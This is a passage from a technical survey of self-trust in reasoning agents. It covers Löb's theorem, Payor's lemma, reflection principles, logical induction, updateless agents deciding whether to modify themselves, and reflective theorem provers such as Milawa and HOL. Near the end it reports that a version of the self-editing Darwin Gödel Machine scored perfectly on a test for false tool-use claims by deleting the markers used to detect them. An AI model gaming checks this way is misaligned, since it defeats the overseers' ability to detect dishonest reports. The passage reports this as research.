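Löb's theorem both made Payor's definition unique and led to the approval of Z. In other work, Payor has looked for models of proof in which the theorem doesn't hold, and has found a way for agents to cooperate on the basis of proofs without it. This relies on Payor's lemma, which states that if T proves □(□x → x) → x, then T proves x. The proof starts from the tautology x → (□x → x), which D1 and D2 turn into □x → □(□x → x). Combined with the assumption, that gives □x → x. By D1, T then proves □(□x → x), and the assumption gives x. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's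 Lemma* points out that this proof uses neither D3 nor a specially built self-referential sentence. In *Comparing Payor & Löb*, Demski (2026) sees more promise in the lemma than in Löb's theorem because the theorem doesn't carry over to uncertain beliefs. He reads □(□x → x) as trust in one's own belief about x, so that Löb's theorem states that anyone who has this trust already believes x. With probabilities that is plainly false, since a person can be confident that their estimate of x is accurate while thinking x very unlikely. Payor's lemma looks easier to adapt, and Demski had already proved a version for probabilities in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* (2023), though he was not yet satisfied that its assumptions were reasonable.

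## Trusting one's later beliefs when belief comes in degrees

An agent that assigns probabilities to its beliefs only needs to hold that its later beliefs will probably be accurate, not that they are bound to be true. It may be able to make this claim about itself, or about a successor that reasons the same way.

### Van Fraassen's reflection principle

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that a person's present probability for A, given that their later probability for A will be r, should be r:

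Pr_now(A, given that Pr_later(A) = r) = r.

If you found out that tomorrow you will be 90% confident of rain at the weekend, you should be 90% confident of it now. So your probability today should be the average of the probabilities you might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely you are to have each. If you think you are equally likely to be 90% or 30% confident tomorrow, you should be 60% confident today.

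Robert Binkley proposed a simpler version in 1968, mentioned in Spohn's *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (2023): if you believe you will believe p tomorrow, you should believe p now. This resembles the release rule, because it applies only to someone who believes they will have the later belief. Van Fraassen's principle is closer to the reflection schema, because it also covers later beliefs that a person merely supposes they might have.

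The principle fails when the later beliefs are worse than the present ones. Spohn's examples include forgetting, tiredness, brainwashing, drugs and prejudice. Someone who expects to be drunk tonight and to feel sure they can drive home safely should not be sure of it now. For such cases, Spohn proposes reversing the principle, so that a person who has forgotten something should defer to their earlier probabilities. In general, he thinks people should defer to whichever state they consider superior. This rule is sensible, but it doesn't help the machine M decide whether its later state will be superior.

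Spohn also limits the principle to empirical statements about the outside world, but M needs it for mathematical statements, such as the statement that a control program never opens both valves. Ordinary probability theory gives every theorem probability 1 from the start, so M could learn nothing from a long calculation. M also needs probabilities for sentences about its own probabilities, which reintroduces self-reference.

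### Probabilities for sentences about probabilities

Let W be the sentence "my probability for this sentence is below 30%". An agent that always knew its own probabilities exactly could not consistently give W any probability. If it gave W less than 30%, it would know that W was true and so give it probability 1. If it gave W 30% or more, it would know that W was false and so give it probability 0.

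Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way around this in 2013. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that a theory can't define truth for its own sentences. Their agent's language has a symbol for the agent's own probabilities, and the agent satisfies this scheme for every sentence φ and all numbers a and b:

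if a < Pr(φ) < b, then Pr("a < Pr(φ) < b") = 1.

In words, if the agent's probability for φ lies strictly between a and b, the agent is certain that it does. Applied to W, the scheme leaves one possibility:

- Suppose Pr(W) is below 0.3. Then it lies strictly between −1 and 0.3, so the agent is certain that it is below 0.3. The agent is therefore certain of W, which contradicts the assumption.
- Suppose Pr(W) is above 0.3. Then the agent is certain that it is above 0.3, and therefore certain that W is false. This is a contradiction too.
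- Suppose Pr(W) is exactly 0.3. Every open interval around 0.3 contains numbers on both sides of it. The agent is certain that its probability lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but it doesn't know whether it is below 0.3. It gives a 30% chance to being slightly below, which is just what Pr(W) = 0.3 requires.

If the scheme also covered intervals that include their endpoints, the agent would be certain that Pr(W) is at least 0.3, and the contradiction would return. Yudkowsky announced the result in the post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*. In the comments, one of the paper's authors called the loss of exact statements a small sacrifice, since programmers don't rely on exact comparisons of decimal numbers either.

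The scheme also limits how wrong the agent can be about its own probabilities. If the agent gives any positive probability to "a ≤ Pr(φ) ≤ b", the statement is true. If it were false, Pr(φ) would lie in some open interval outside this range, and the agent would be certain of that and so give the statement probability zero.

The proof that such an agent is possible takes each assignment of probabilities that obeys the usual laws and forms the set of all assignments that give probability 1 to what the scheme requires about it. A theorem by Shizuo Kakutani guarantees that some assignment belongs to its own set, and that assignment satisfies the scheme. The proof gives no method for computing it. Yudkowsky wrote that the Löbian obstacle would remain until someone had a computable version and had worked through the case of a self-modifying agent.

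The scheme also doesn't single out a sensible assignment of probabilities. A commenter on the post considered the sentence "my probability for this sentence is below 10%", which must have probability 10%. An agent can choose between a sure 5 and a gamble that pays 10 if the sentence is false and nothing if it is true. The gamble is worth 9, but there seems to be an assignment that satisfies the scheme and makes the agent take the 5. Under this assignment, the agent is certain that it won't take the gamble and thinks that the sentence would probably be true if it did. The scheme allows this because it doesn't constrain what the agent believes about a choice with probability 0.

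More importantly for trust, the scheme is about whether the agent knows its probabilities, not whether they are accurate. For example, W is false if the agent's probability for W is at least 30%. Conditional on its probability being that high, the agent therefore assigns W a probability of 0, whereas van Fraassen's principle would require at least 30%.

### Belief that runs ahead of proof

Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and colleagues presented a computable approach in *Logical Induction* (2016). A logical inductor assigns probabilities Pr_n to sentences on each day n, while a separate program slowly lists the theorems of T. We can think of each probability as the price of a ticket that pays a dollar if the sentence is true. The inductor must set its prices so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

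An inductor can assign high probability to theorems before they are proved. If an efficient program produces a sequence of sentences φ_1, φ_2, ..., all of which are theorems of T, then Pr_n(φ_n) approaches 1 as n grows, even if the proof of φ_n appears long after day n. If these probabilities stayed too low, a trader could keep buying tickets at the corresponding prices and collect a dollar whenever a proof appeared. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, compares the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who learns to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of them. An inductor could come to trust M's proof-searching assistant in the same way.

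The inductor thereby acquires a limited version of the reflection schema. For any particular N, T proves "if φ has a proof of at most N symbols, then φ", because T can check every candidate proof. If N is given by a computable function f of n, the statements "if φ_n has a proof of at most f(n) symbols, then φ_n" are all theorems, so the inductor comes to believe them long before anyone could check the candidate proofs.

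Without a length limit, the result is weaker. If a program runs forever but T can't prove that it does, the inductor's probability that the program will eventually stop doesn't shrink to zero. A search for a contradiction in a consistent T is such a program. The inductor therefore never becomes certain that T is consistent, although it comes to trust that the search won't find a contradiction within any specified length of time.

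### The self-trust theorem

Let f(n) be a later day, such as day 2n. An inductor's probability for φ_n on day n is approximately the probability it expects to have on day f(n), so it doesn't expect its probability to move in any particular direction.

An inductor can meet this condition without trusting its later beliefs. For example, it might give φ a probability of 50% and be sure that by day f(n) it will have worked out whether φ is true and will then believe the opposite. It expects its later probability to be 0 if φ is true and 1 if φ is false. The average is 50%, as required, but it is sure that its later belief will be wrong.

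Trusting one's later beliefs seems to require that the present probability of φ, conditional on the later probability of φ being above p, is at least p. A logical inductor doesn't meet this requirement, for good reason. Let χ be the sentence "on day f(n), my probability for χ will be below p". If the later probability of χ is above p, then χ is false, so conditional on that, the inductor should now give χ a probability of about 0. Conditioning gives today's inductor exact information about the later probability, which the later stage can't use when it sets that probability.

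The self-trust theorem therefore blurs the condition slightly. Let Ind_δ(x > p) be 0 when x is at most p, 1 when x is at least p + δ, and in between let it rise in a straight line. Let 1(φ) be 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false, and let E_n be the inductor's expectation on day n. Then:

E_n[1(φ_n) × Ind_δ(Pr_{f(n)}(φ_n) > p)] ≳ p × E_n[Ind_δ(Pr_{f(n)}(φ_n) > p)].

The sign ≳ means that the left side is at least as large as the right, apart from an error that shrinks to zero as n grows.

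For example, take p = 0.8 and δ = 0.01. Suppose the expectation on the right is 0.5, meaning that the inductor sees about a 50% chance that it will be more than 80% confident of φ_n on day f(n). The right side is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the inductor must give a probability of at least about 40% to φ_n being true and its later confidence being above 80%, both together. It therefore now expects φ_n to be true in at least about 80% of the cases where it later has this much confidence.

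The inductor that expects to believe the opposite of the truth fails this test, because the left side is 0. The sentence χ does not cause a failure, because its later probability settles so close to p that the blurred indicator is almost 0, which makes both sides almost 0.

This theorem could partly serve the purpose that the reflection schema was meant to serve in a handover. Suppose M is a logical inductor, and let φ_n be "the action I take on day f(n) keeps the valves from opening together". If M's later stage acts only when it is more than 99% confident of φ_n, then M can be about 99% confident that an action taken with such confidence is safe, without knowing which action it will take.

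Under the theorem, the inductor trusts what it will actually have concluded by a given day. That conclusion, Pr_{f(n)}(φ_n), is the result of a finite calculation, whereas □φ means that φ has a proof in T, even if nobody ever finds it. The inductor's trust is therefore limited to actual conclusions, as in "believe what has been proved", but those conclusions need not be proved.

However, the guarantee holds only in the limit. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* acknowledges that the known bounds on how quickly the errors shrink are poor, and Demski and colleagues note that an inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. If M has to decide today whether to leave the plant to its later self, it can't tell from the theorem whether the errors are small enough yet.

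### An argument that another argument exists

Mathematicians also rely on arguments that fall short of proof. A random number below N is prime with probability roughly 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes two apart below N, and infinitely many altogether. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) look for a program, which they call a heuristic estimator, that can evaluate such arguments. Given a quantity and a set of arguments about it, the estimator would return a best guess and revise that guess when given more arguments.

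In an appendix, they consider how an estimator might trust itself. Suppose it has seen an argument that there is a second argument for X being large, but it hasn't seen the second argument. If it trusts itself, it would still raise its estimate of X. M is in a similar position when it has proved □A but not A.

They suggest that Löb's theorem doesn't apply here. The estimator would treat the existence of an argument as evidence that X is large. It wouldn't have to give high probability to the implication "if there is such an argument, then X is large", which is the counterpart of □A → A.

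It would be right not to, because heuristic arguments can lead to false conclusions. The reasoning that predicts infinitely many pairs of primes two apart also predicts infinitely many pairs one apart. But one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair.

A self-trusting estimator might also be able to conclude that ZFC, which is ZF with the axiom of choice, is consistent. ZFC proves that, for every finite set of its axioms, there is a ZFC proof that the set is consistent. An estimator that accepted ZFC and found the existence of a proof persuasive would consider each finite set almost surely consistent. Since there are only countably many of these sets, it could conclude that they are almost surely all consistent, and therefore that ZFC is. This is the step from "for every n, □A(n)" to "for every n, A(n)", which T can't take in general.

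The defective theory PA⁺ shows why this should not be too reassuring. It proves that every sentence has a proof, so an estimator that accepted its axioms would have a reason to believe each sentence and a reason to believe its negation. The result would depend on how the estimator weighed conflicting arguments, and nobody has worked this out. Christiano, Neyman and Xu call this part of their paper speculation, and they know of no estimator that meets even their six basic requirements.

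Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, add the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Write Est(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given the arguments in Π. If Π′ contains only some of these arguments, then:

Est(Est(Y | Π) | Π′) = Est(Y | Π′).

In their example, Y is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no information, the estimator should count each digit as 4.5, which gives 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5. Before it sees that proof, the estimator should expect its later estimate to be 90.

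This matches the consequence of van Fraassen's principle that today's probability is the average of tomorrow's, and it has the same weakness. An estimator that expected to believe the opposite of the truth could still satisfy it. A further condition, error orthogonality, excludes such estimators by requiring that the error in an estimate be uncorrelated with the estimator's other estimates from the same arguments or fewer. If an estimator always believed the opposite of the truth, its high estimates would always be too high, so its errors would be predictable from its estimates.

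Both conditions are hard to use as tests. An estimator could satisfy the displayed equation by recognising questions about its own estimates and returning the required answer. Without this shortcut, it would have to reason about its own output, which is difficult because any good estimator is likely to be a complicated program.

### Decisions that the agent can't foresee

An agent that maximises expected utility can compare its successor's likely choices with the choices it could fix in advance. Demski and colleagues study this comparison for agents that follow updateless decision theory (UDT). Wei Dai introduced UDT, which tells an agent to do what it would have wanted to commit to before making its observations.

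Under UDT 1.1, the agent chooses a whole policy, with a response to every possible observation. If the problem is fair, meaning that only outward behaviour matters, then any policy that includes self-modification can be matched by an equally good one that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But this result has little to do with trust, because the agent has already decided everything its later self will do. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had asked for more. Under their Vingean principle, a theory of tiling should allow for an agent that can't predict its successor's choices and has to rely on general facts about how the successor makes them.

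UDT 1.0 is more suitable, since the agent chooses each response separately. But the agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has two occasions to press a green or a red button, and receives $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it presses red now too. It would then do better to rewrite itself, so any tiling theorem has to exclude such cases.

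To see how the main theorem works, suppose M follows UDT 1.0 and is deciding at nine o'clock whether to hard-wire its response to an alarm at noon. The theorem has five assumptions:

- **Limited self-modification:** a modification fixes exactly one response to another observation, and can't force a further modification.
- **Fine-grained fairness:** hard-wiring a response is worth the same as only pretending to, given that M would respond that way anyway.
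- **Faith in joint argmax:** if M's noon response will be whichever one belongs to the best combination of actions, M expects at least as much utility as from any particular combination.
- **Action coordination:** M is certain that the best noon response considered alone also belongs to the best combination.
- **Knowledge of the decision procedure:** M is certain that it will use UDT 1.0 at noon.

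Under these assumptions, M never strictly prefers to modify itself. Suppose it is thinking of hard-wiring "shut down".

1. By fairness, this is worth the same as pretending to hard-wire the response and then shutting down at noon.
2. That combination is worth no more than the best combination without self-modification.
3. By faith in joint argmax, M can expect at least as much if it takes the best action at nine and its noon response is whichever one belongs to the best combination.
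4. By action coordination, UDT 1.0 would choose that response at noon.
5. M knows that it will use UDT 1.0 at noon, so it can expect this much without hard-wiring anything.

M needs to be confident about how good its response will be, even if it doesn't know which response it will choose. Suppose M expects a utility of 7 from shutting down at noon, but only 6 from leaving the choice open, because it isn't sure that its noon calculation will select shutting down. M would then prefer to hard-wire "shut down", and the theorem avoids this case only by assuming faith in joint argmax. Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and call it "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle".

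The assumption plays much the same part as the reflection schema did for the proof-based agent. Löb's theorem doesn't rule out this assumption, which is progress. But the result still assumes M's trust in its later choice instead of having M derive that trust from more basic facts about its reasoning.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up to this work, tries to replace the assumption with learning. It starts by allowing an error of up to ε. If leaving the choice open seems at most ε worse than the best combination, then self-modification can seem at most ε better, because the proof uses the assumption only once and no later step magnifies the error. In the example with 7 and 6, ε would be 1.

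The follow-up considers an agent that faces such decisions over many rounds and learns how much each combination of actions is worth. The apparent advantage of self-modification, averaged over the rounds, shrinks to zero. One version of the result needs extra assumptions about the decisions, such as that M's action at nine carries no information about its response at noon. Another version doesn't need these assumptions but requires the agent to try every combination infinitely often, though more and more rarely.

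A guarantee about an average is weak for a decision that can't be undone. The advantage could remain large on rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on even though its average went to zero, and a single bad modification might be permanent. Exploration is also risky in a chemical plant, where one of the combinations to try could open both valves.

The proof also depends on the agent and its successor sharing one set of probabilities. The follow-up leaves open what happens when the successor runs its own logical inductor, as it probably would if M built a separate machine and switched itself off.

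## Proof checkers that verify and replace themselves

Theorem provers are programs that help people construct formal proofs and check every step. Their users often want to add a faster method of proof. They then face a practical version of M's question, which is whether the program may accept a statement because the new method shows that a proof exists, or must have the proof itself.

### Expanding a shortcut or trusting it

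In 1929 Stanisław Leśniewski pointed out that, in the logic whose only connective is ≡ ("if and only if"), a formula is provable exactly when every letter in it occurs an even number of times. For example, (p ≡ q) ≡ (q ≡ p) is provable, since p and q each occur twice. Counting letters therefore shows whether a formula is provable, and is much easier than finding a proof.

*Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving* (Harrison, 1995) describes two ways for a prover to use such a shortcut. The first comes from Edinburgh LCF, a prover from the 1970s. In provers of this kind, only the primitive rules of the logic can produce a theorem. Users can write programs that plan a proof in any way they like, but the programs must carry out the plan with those rules. A faulty program may fail to find a proof, but it can't produce a false theorem, so nobody needs to verify it.

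The second way is reflection. Let DP be a test that a program can run on a formula, such as counting its letters. The user first proves, inside the prover, that DP(φ) → □φ. Then, if φ passes the test, the prover concludes □φ and accepts φ without constructing a proof of it. The step from □φ to φ is the release rule, which is safe if the logic is Σ1-sound.

Users may also want to reason about proofs that already use the rule. The box in the rule means provability without the rule, so these proofs need a second box. Proofs that use the rule for the second box need a third, and so on. By Löb's theorem, no single box can cover them all. The developers of Nuprl, a prover for constructive mathematics, considered two solutions. One was an infinite sequence of logics, each with a rule for the next. The other was a single logic in which every use of the rule has a number, and any uses inside the proof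 it relies on must have lower numbers. Fallenstein wanted this kind of countdown to exclude an endless chain of thesis advisors.

Harrison doubted that provers needed reflection. He found no theoretical argument or case study to support the common claim that LCF-style provers were hopelessly slow. For instance, a program can show that two sums are equal by checking that they have the same terms in a different order. Rearranging one sum into the other with primitive rules takes longer, but perhaps only by a constant factor. He also pointed out that existing uses of reflection left a gap, because people proved that a mathematical function was correct and then ran a program that merely resembled it.

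### Milawa's eleven levels

Jared Davis built Milawa, a prover that relies on reflection throughout. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes how it works and closes the gap that Harrison noticed.

Milawa has a kernel of 1,700 lines of Lisp. The kernel starts with a simple proof checker, Level 1, which accepts only proofs written out in the primitive rules. A command called "switch" replaces the current checker with a new one, on condition that the current checker has accepted a proof of the *fidelity claim*:

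for every x and φ, if the new checker accepts x as a proof of φ, then □φ.

Here □φ means that there is a proof of φ that Level 1 would accept. The new checker doesn't have to produce that proof.

One of the new rules in Level 2 goes from "A or B" to "B or A". Level 1 has no such rule, but it can reach the same conclusion in three lines:

1. A or B. This is given.
2. Not-A or A. This is an instance of a primitive rule.
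3. B or A. This follows from lines 1 and 2 by the cut rule, which goes from "A or B" and "not-A or C" to "B or C".

Davis wrote a function that produces these lines for any A and B, and proved that Level 1 always accepts the result. So whenever Level 2 applies this new rule to a provable statement, the conclusion is provable too. Level 2 has 26 new rules, and a similar argument for each establishes the fidelity claim.

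The Level 1 proof of that claim involves 4,188 theorems and takes up 1.7 gigabytes. Once Level 1 has checked it, the kernel switches to Level 2, which checks the fidelity claim for Level 3. The process continues up to Level 11, which can carry out a sequence of automatic proof methods as one step. Davis first planned to verify these methods directly with Level 1, but the proofs were overwhelmingly large.

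Davis and Myreen measured the saving by proving the same theorem at every level. The theorem concerns the part of Milawa that evaluates expressions. The table gives results for some of the levels, with size measured in conses, the pairs from which Lisp builds its data.

| Level | Size of proof (million conses) | Time to check (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Construction failed with more than 25 GB allocated | – |
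| 2 | 8,289 | 31,451 |
| 6 | 426 | 2,737 |
| 9 | 129 | 440 |
| 11 | 27 | 163 |

The Level 11 proof is about 300 times smaller than the Level 2 proof, and checking it takes less than three minutes instead of almost nine hours. The saving varies a lot from one theorem to another.

These figures show that reflection can make an impractical proof practical, but they don't refute Harrison, because they compare Milawa with its own lower levels, whose logic is very basic. Davis and Myreen expect that proofs in the richer logics of LCF-style provers would be much shorter to begin with, and those provers can also discard intermediate steps after using them.

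### Why Löb's theorem allows the switch

The fidelity claim concludes □φ rather than φ, so proving it requires showing how to turn one kind of proof into another, but doesn't require showing that what Milawa proves is true. Löb's theorem therefore doesn't prevent this proof. Every new checker must meet the same standard, provability at Level 1, whichever checker is in use at the time. According to Kookamara's project web page, *Milawa*, checker A verifies B and B verifies C, but all of them accept only the formulas that A accepts.

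The kernel still follows the release rule. When Level 2 accepts a proof of φ, the kernel has established □φ and records φ as a theorem, even though nobody has written out a Level 1 proof.

Each further level relies on the rule once more. If Level 2 accepts φ, the logic proves that φ has a Level 1 proof, so □□φ is true. Level 3's fidelity claim has only a Level 2 proof, so if Level 3 accepts φ, we can conclude only □□□φ. For Level 11 there are eleven boxes. If the logic is Σ1-sound, we can remove ten of them one at a time, which leaves □φ, so φ has a Level 1 proof.

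Consistency alone would not be enough. If Milawa's logic had the same defect as PA⁺ and proved that 0 = 1 has a Level 1 proof, it would prove the fidelity claim for every checker, including one that accepts 0 = 1.

Milawa also can't install some harmless checkers. Suppose a new checker accepts φ when it receives a Level 1 proof of □φ. Its fidelity claim would be □□φ → □φ for every φ, the kind of implication that kept Payor's agent Q from accepting R. Yet the kernel itself makes this kind of step whenever it uses a higher level. The step needs no proof there because the switch command is part of the kernel's main loop, which stays the same when the checker changes.

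So Milawa replaces the part of itself that checks proofs, but not the part that decides whether to replace it. The machine M could use the same method to check its own proofs faster. But the method wouldn't let M1 hand the chemical plant to M2, because M1 could conclude from the fidelity claim only that M2's licences will have proofs, not that they will be true.

### Proving the kernel sound from outside

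Someone still has to show that what Level 1 accepts is true. In his dissertation, *A self-verifying theorem prover*, Davis left this to the ordinary "social process" of mathematics, on the grounds that Level 1 is simple enough for people to read and check. Davis and Myreen later proved it with another theorem prover, HOL4. They established three things:

- Milawa's logic is sound.
- The kernel's code follows that logic, and any checker that passes the switch command's test does too.
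- Jitawa, a Lisp system that they wrote to run Milawa, executes the kernel correctly. This proof covers about 8,200 x86 machine instructions.

Together these imply that when the kernel runs on Jitawa, any formula it prints as a theorem is true. Milawa could not prove this about itself, but HOL4 can because its logic, higher-order logic (HOL), is stronger.

The theorem allows Jitawa to stop with an error message, for instance when it runs out of memory, so a system that always stopped at once would also satisfy it. To rule this out, Davis and Myreen ran the whole sequence of eleven levels on Jitawa. The run took five days and finished without an error.

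They found two minor bugs in code that many careful people had read, but no mistake that would have let Milawa prove something false. They also say a sceptic could still question HOL4, the computer that ran it, their model of the x86 processor, the operating system, and their definition of truth for formulas in Milawa's logic.

### Reflection for higher-order logic

HOL4 can be used to prove Milawa sound, but the same problem arises when HOL4 is applied to its own logic. Harrison had already shown, for the related prover HOL Light, that ordinary HOL can prove the consistency of HOL with one axiom removed, and that HOL with one axiom added can prove the consistency of ordinary HOL.

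*Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, by Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, defines the meaning of HOL's formulas inside HOL4 and proves that HOL's rules are sound, meaning that every theorem of HOL is true in every model of HOL. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because the proof doesn't show that HOL has a model. If HOL had no model, the soundness result would hold trivially, without implying that any theorem of HOL is true.

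Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, add the assumption that a large cardinal exists, which roughly means that the universe of sets is big enough to contain a smaller universe that also obeys the usual axioms. They use the smaller universe to build a model of HOL within HOL4. According to MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), Kumar previously had to assume a whole model of set theory, but he and Fallenstein now derive one from a simpler axiom.

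The reflection principle then takes three steps:

1. Suppose that HOL proves φ.
2. By soundness, φ is true in the model.
3. Truth in the model agrees with φ itself, so φ.

Step 3 needs an argument because the model has its own versions of objects such as the whole numbers. By Tarski's theorem, HOL has no general definition of truth for its own sentences, so one argument can't cover every φ. Fallenstein and Kumar instead wrote an algorithm that takes a particular φ and proves that it means the same thing inside and outside the model. The algorithm follows the LCF style, so a bug in it can't produce a false theorem.

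With the extra assumption, HOL4 can prove "if HOL proves φ, then φ". Löb's theorem doesn't apply because the HOL in this statement lacks the assumption. A handover on this basis is like the step from T1 to T0. The parent can trust a child that reasons in plain HOL, but that child can't use the cardinal to trust a child of its own.

Fallenstein and Kumar lessen this asymmetry with a method from *Vingean Reflection* called model polymorphism. It assumes a hierarchy of large cardinals. If there are t + 1 cardinals, the largest gives a smaller universe that contains the other t. An agent that assumes t + 1 can therefore trust conclusions that its successor reaches by assuming t. The value of t stays unspecified, as in parametric polymorphism, so the agents can repeat the argument.

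Fallenstein and Kumar aim to verify systems that replace themselves completely, including the replacement mechanism, while always satisfying some safety property, a requirement that Milawa's main loop doesn't have to meet. They mechanised the reasoning that such a system would need, which depends on axioms that HOL can't prove. Many set theorists accept large cardinal axioms of this kind, but an agent would have to assume them from the start.

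### Languages that cannot interpret themselves

Löb's theorem also limits programming languages. In some languages, a type corresponds to a statement, and a program of that type counts as a proof of it. For example, a program of type A → B turns any proof of A into a proof of B. We can then read □A as the type of source code for programs of type A.

A self-interpreter is a program that takes source code written in its own language and runs it. If it works for every type, it has type □A → A for every A, which is the reflection schema. In their 2016 paper on Löb's theorem and dependently typed quining, Jason Gross, Jack Gallagher and Benya Fallenstein conclude that if the language validates Löb's theorem, such a self-interpreter yields a program of every type, including the type that corresponds to 0 = 1.

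In a language like Python this would do no harm, because the program could run forever without returning anything. But in a total language, every program finishes and returns a value of its type, and the type for 0 = 1 has no values. So a total language that validates Löb's theorem can't have a self-interpreter.

Provers usually require functions to be total in order to avoid contradictions. Milawa, for example, accepts a recursive definition only after a proof that the function terminates on every input. Without this requirement, it could accept f(x) = f(x) + 1, which contradicts its theorem that no object equals itself plus one.

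A language in which every program terminates can still have a self-interpreter. In 2016 Matt Brown and Jens Palsberg wrote one for Fω, a typed language of this kind. It follows that Fω doesn't validate Löb's theorem, but a theory that contains Peano arithmetic can't avoid the theorem in this way.

### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine in 2003. It can rewrite any part of its software, including its main loop and the part that searches for proofs.

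The machine begins with an ordinary program for acting in its environment, and runs a proof searcher alongside it. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial software, what it knows about the environment, and a utility function, such as the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. The searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof of this statement:

the utility of making the rewrite now is higher than the utility of not making it and continuing to search.

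When the searcher finds such a proof, the machine makes the rewrite. Schmidhuber's theorem states that every such rewrite is "globally optimal", meaning that making it is better than waiting for the searcher to find another one. This follows almost directly from the statement the machine has to prove, since the alternative to rewriting includes everything the searcher might find later.

The theorem assumes that someone can express the utility function formally and that the axioms are consistent. Consistency seems too weak, because if consistent axioms describe the hardware wrongly, the machine can prove that a rewrite is beneficial when it will stop the machine from working. The axioms need to be true, at least in what they imply about utility. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine has to ignore improvements whose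 benefit it can't prove.

Schmidhuber also argues that the machine needs no separate process for judging its later rewrites, because the utility of a rewrite already includes the effects of those that follow it. That is true, but it brings back the Löbian obstacle. For example, a rewrite that only doubles the speed of the proof searcher is useful only if the searcher goes on to find good rewrites, and the machine can't infer that they will be good just because each will come with a proof. The optimality theorem doesn't help, because it applies only to rewrites for which the machine already has the proof.

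The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues presented in 2025, replaces proof with testing. It is a programming assistant that is built around a fixed language model and edits its own code. It runs each new version on programming problems and keeps an archive of versions to build on. Over 80 rounds, its score on the SWE-bench benchmark rose from 20% to 50%. Testing avoids Löb's theorem, but a version can pass a test without having the property the test is supposed to measure. In one experiment, the researchers asked the system to stop claiming that it had used tools when it hadn't. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers they used to detect such claims.

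A version's own score also doesn't show how good its successors will be. Later in 2025, Wenyi Wang, Schmidhuber and colleagues reported that the two often don't match, and that a high-scoring version can have poor descendants. Their Huxley–Gödel Machine therefore chooses which versions to develop further based on their descendants' test results so far.
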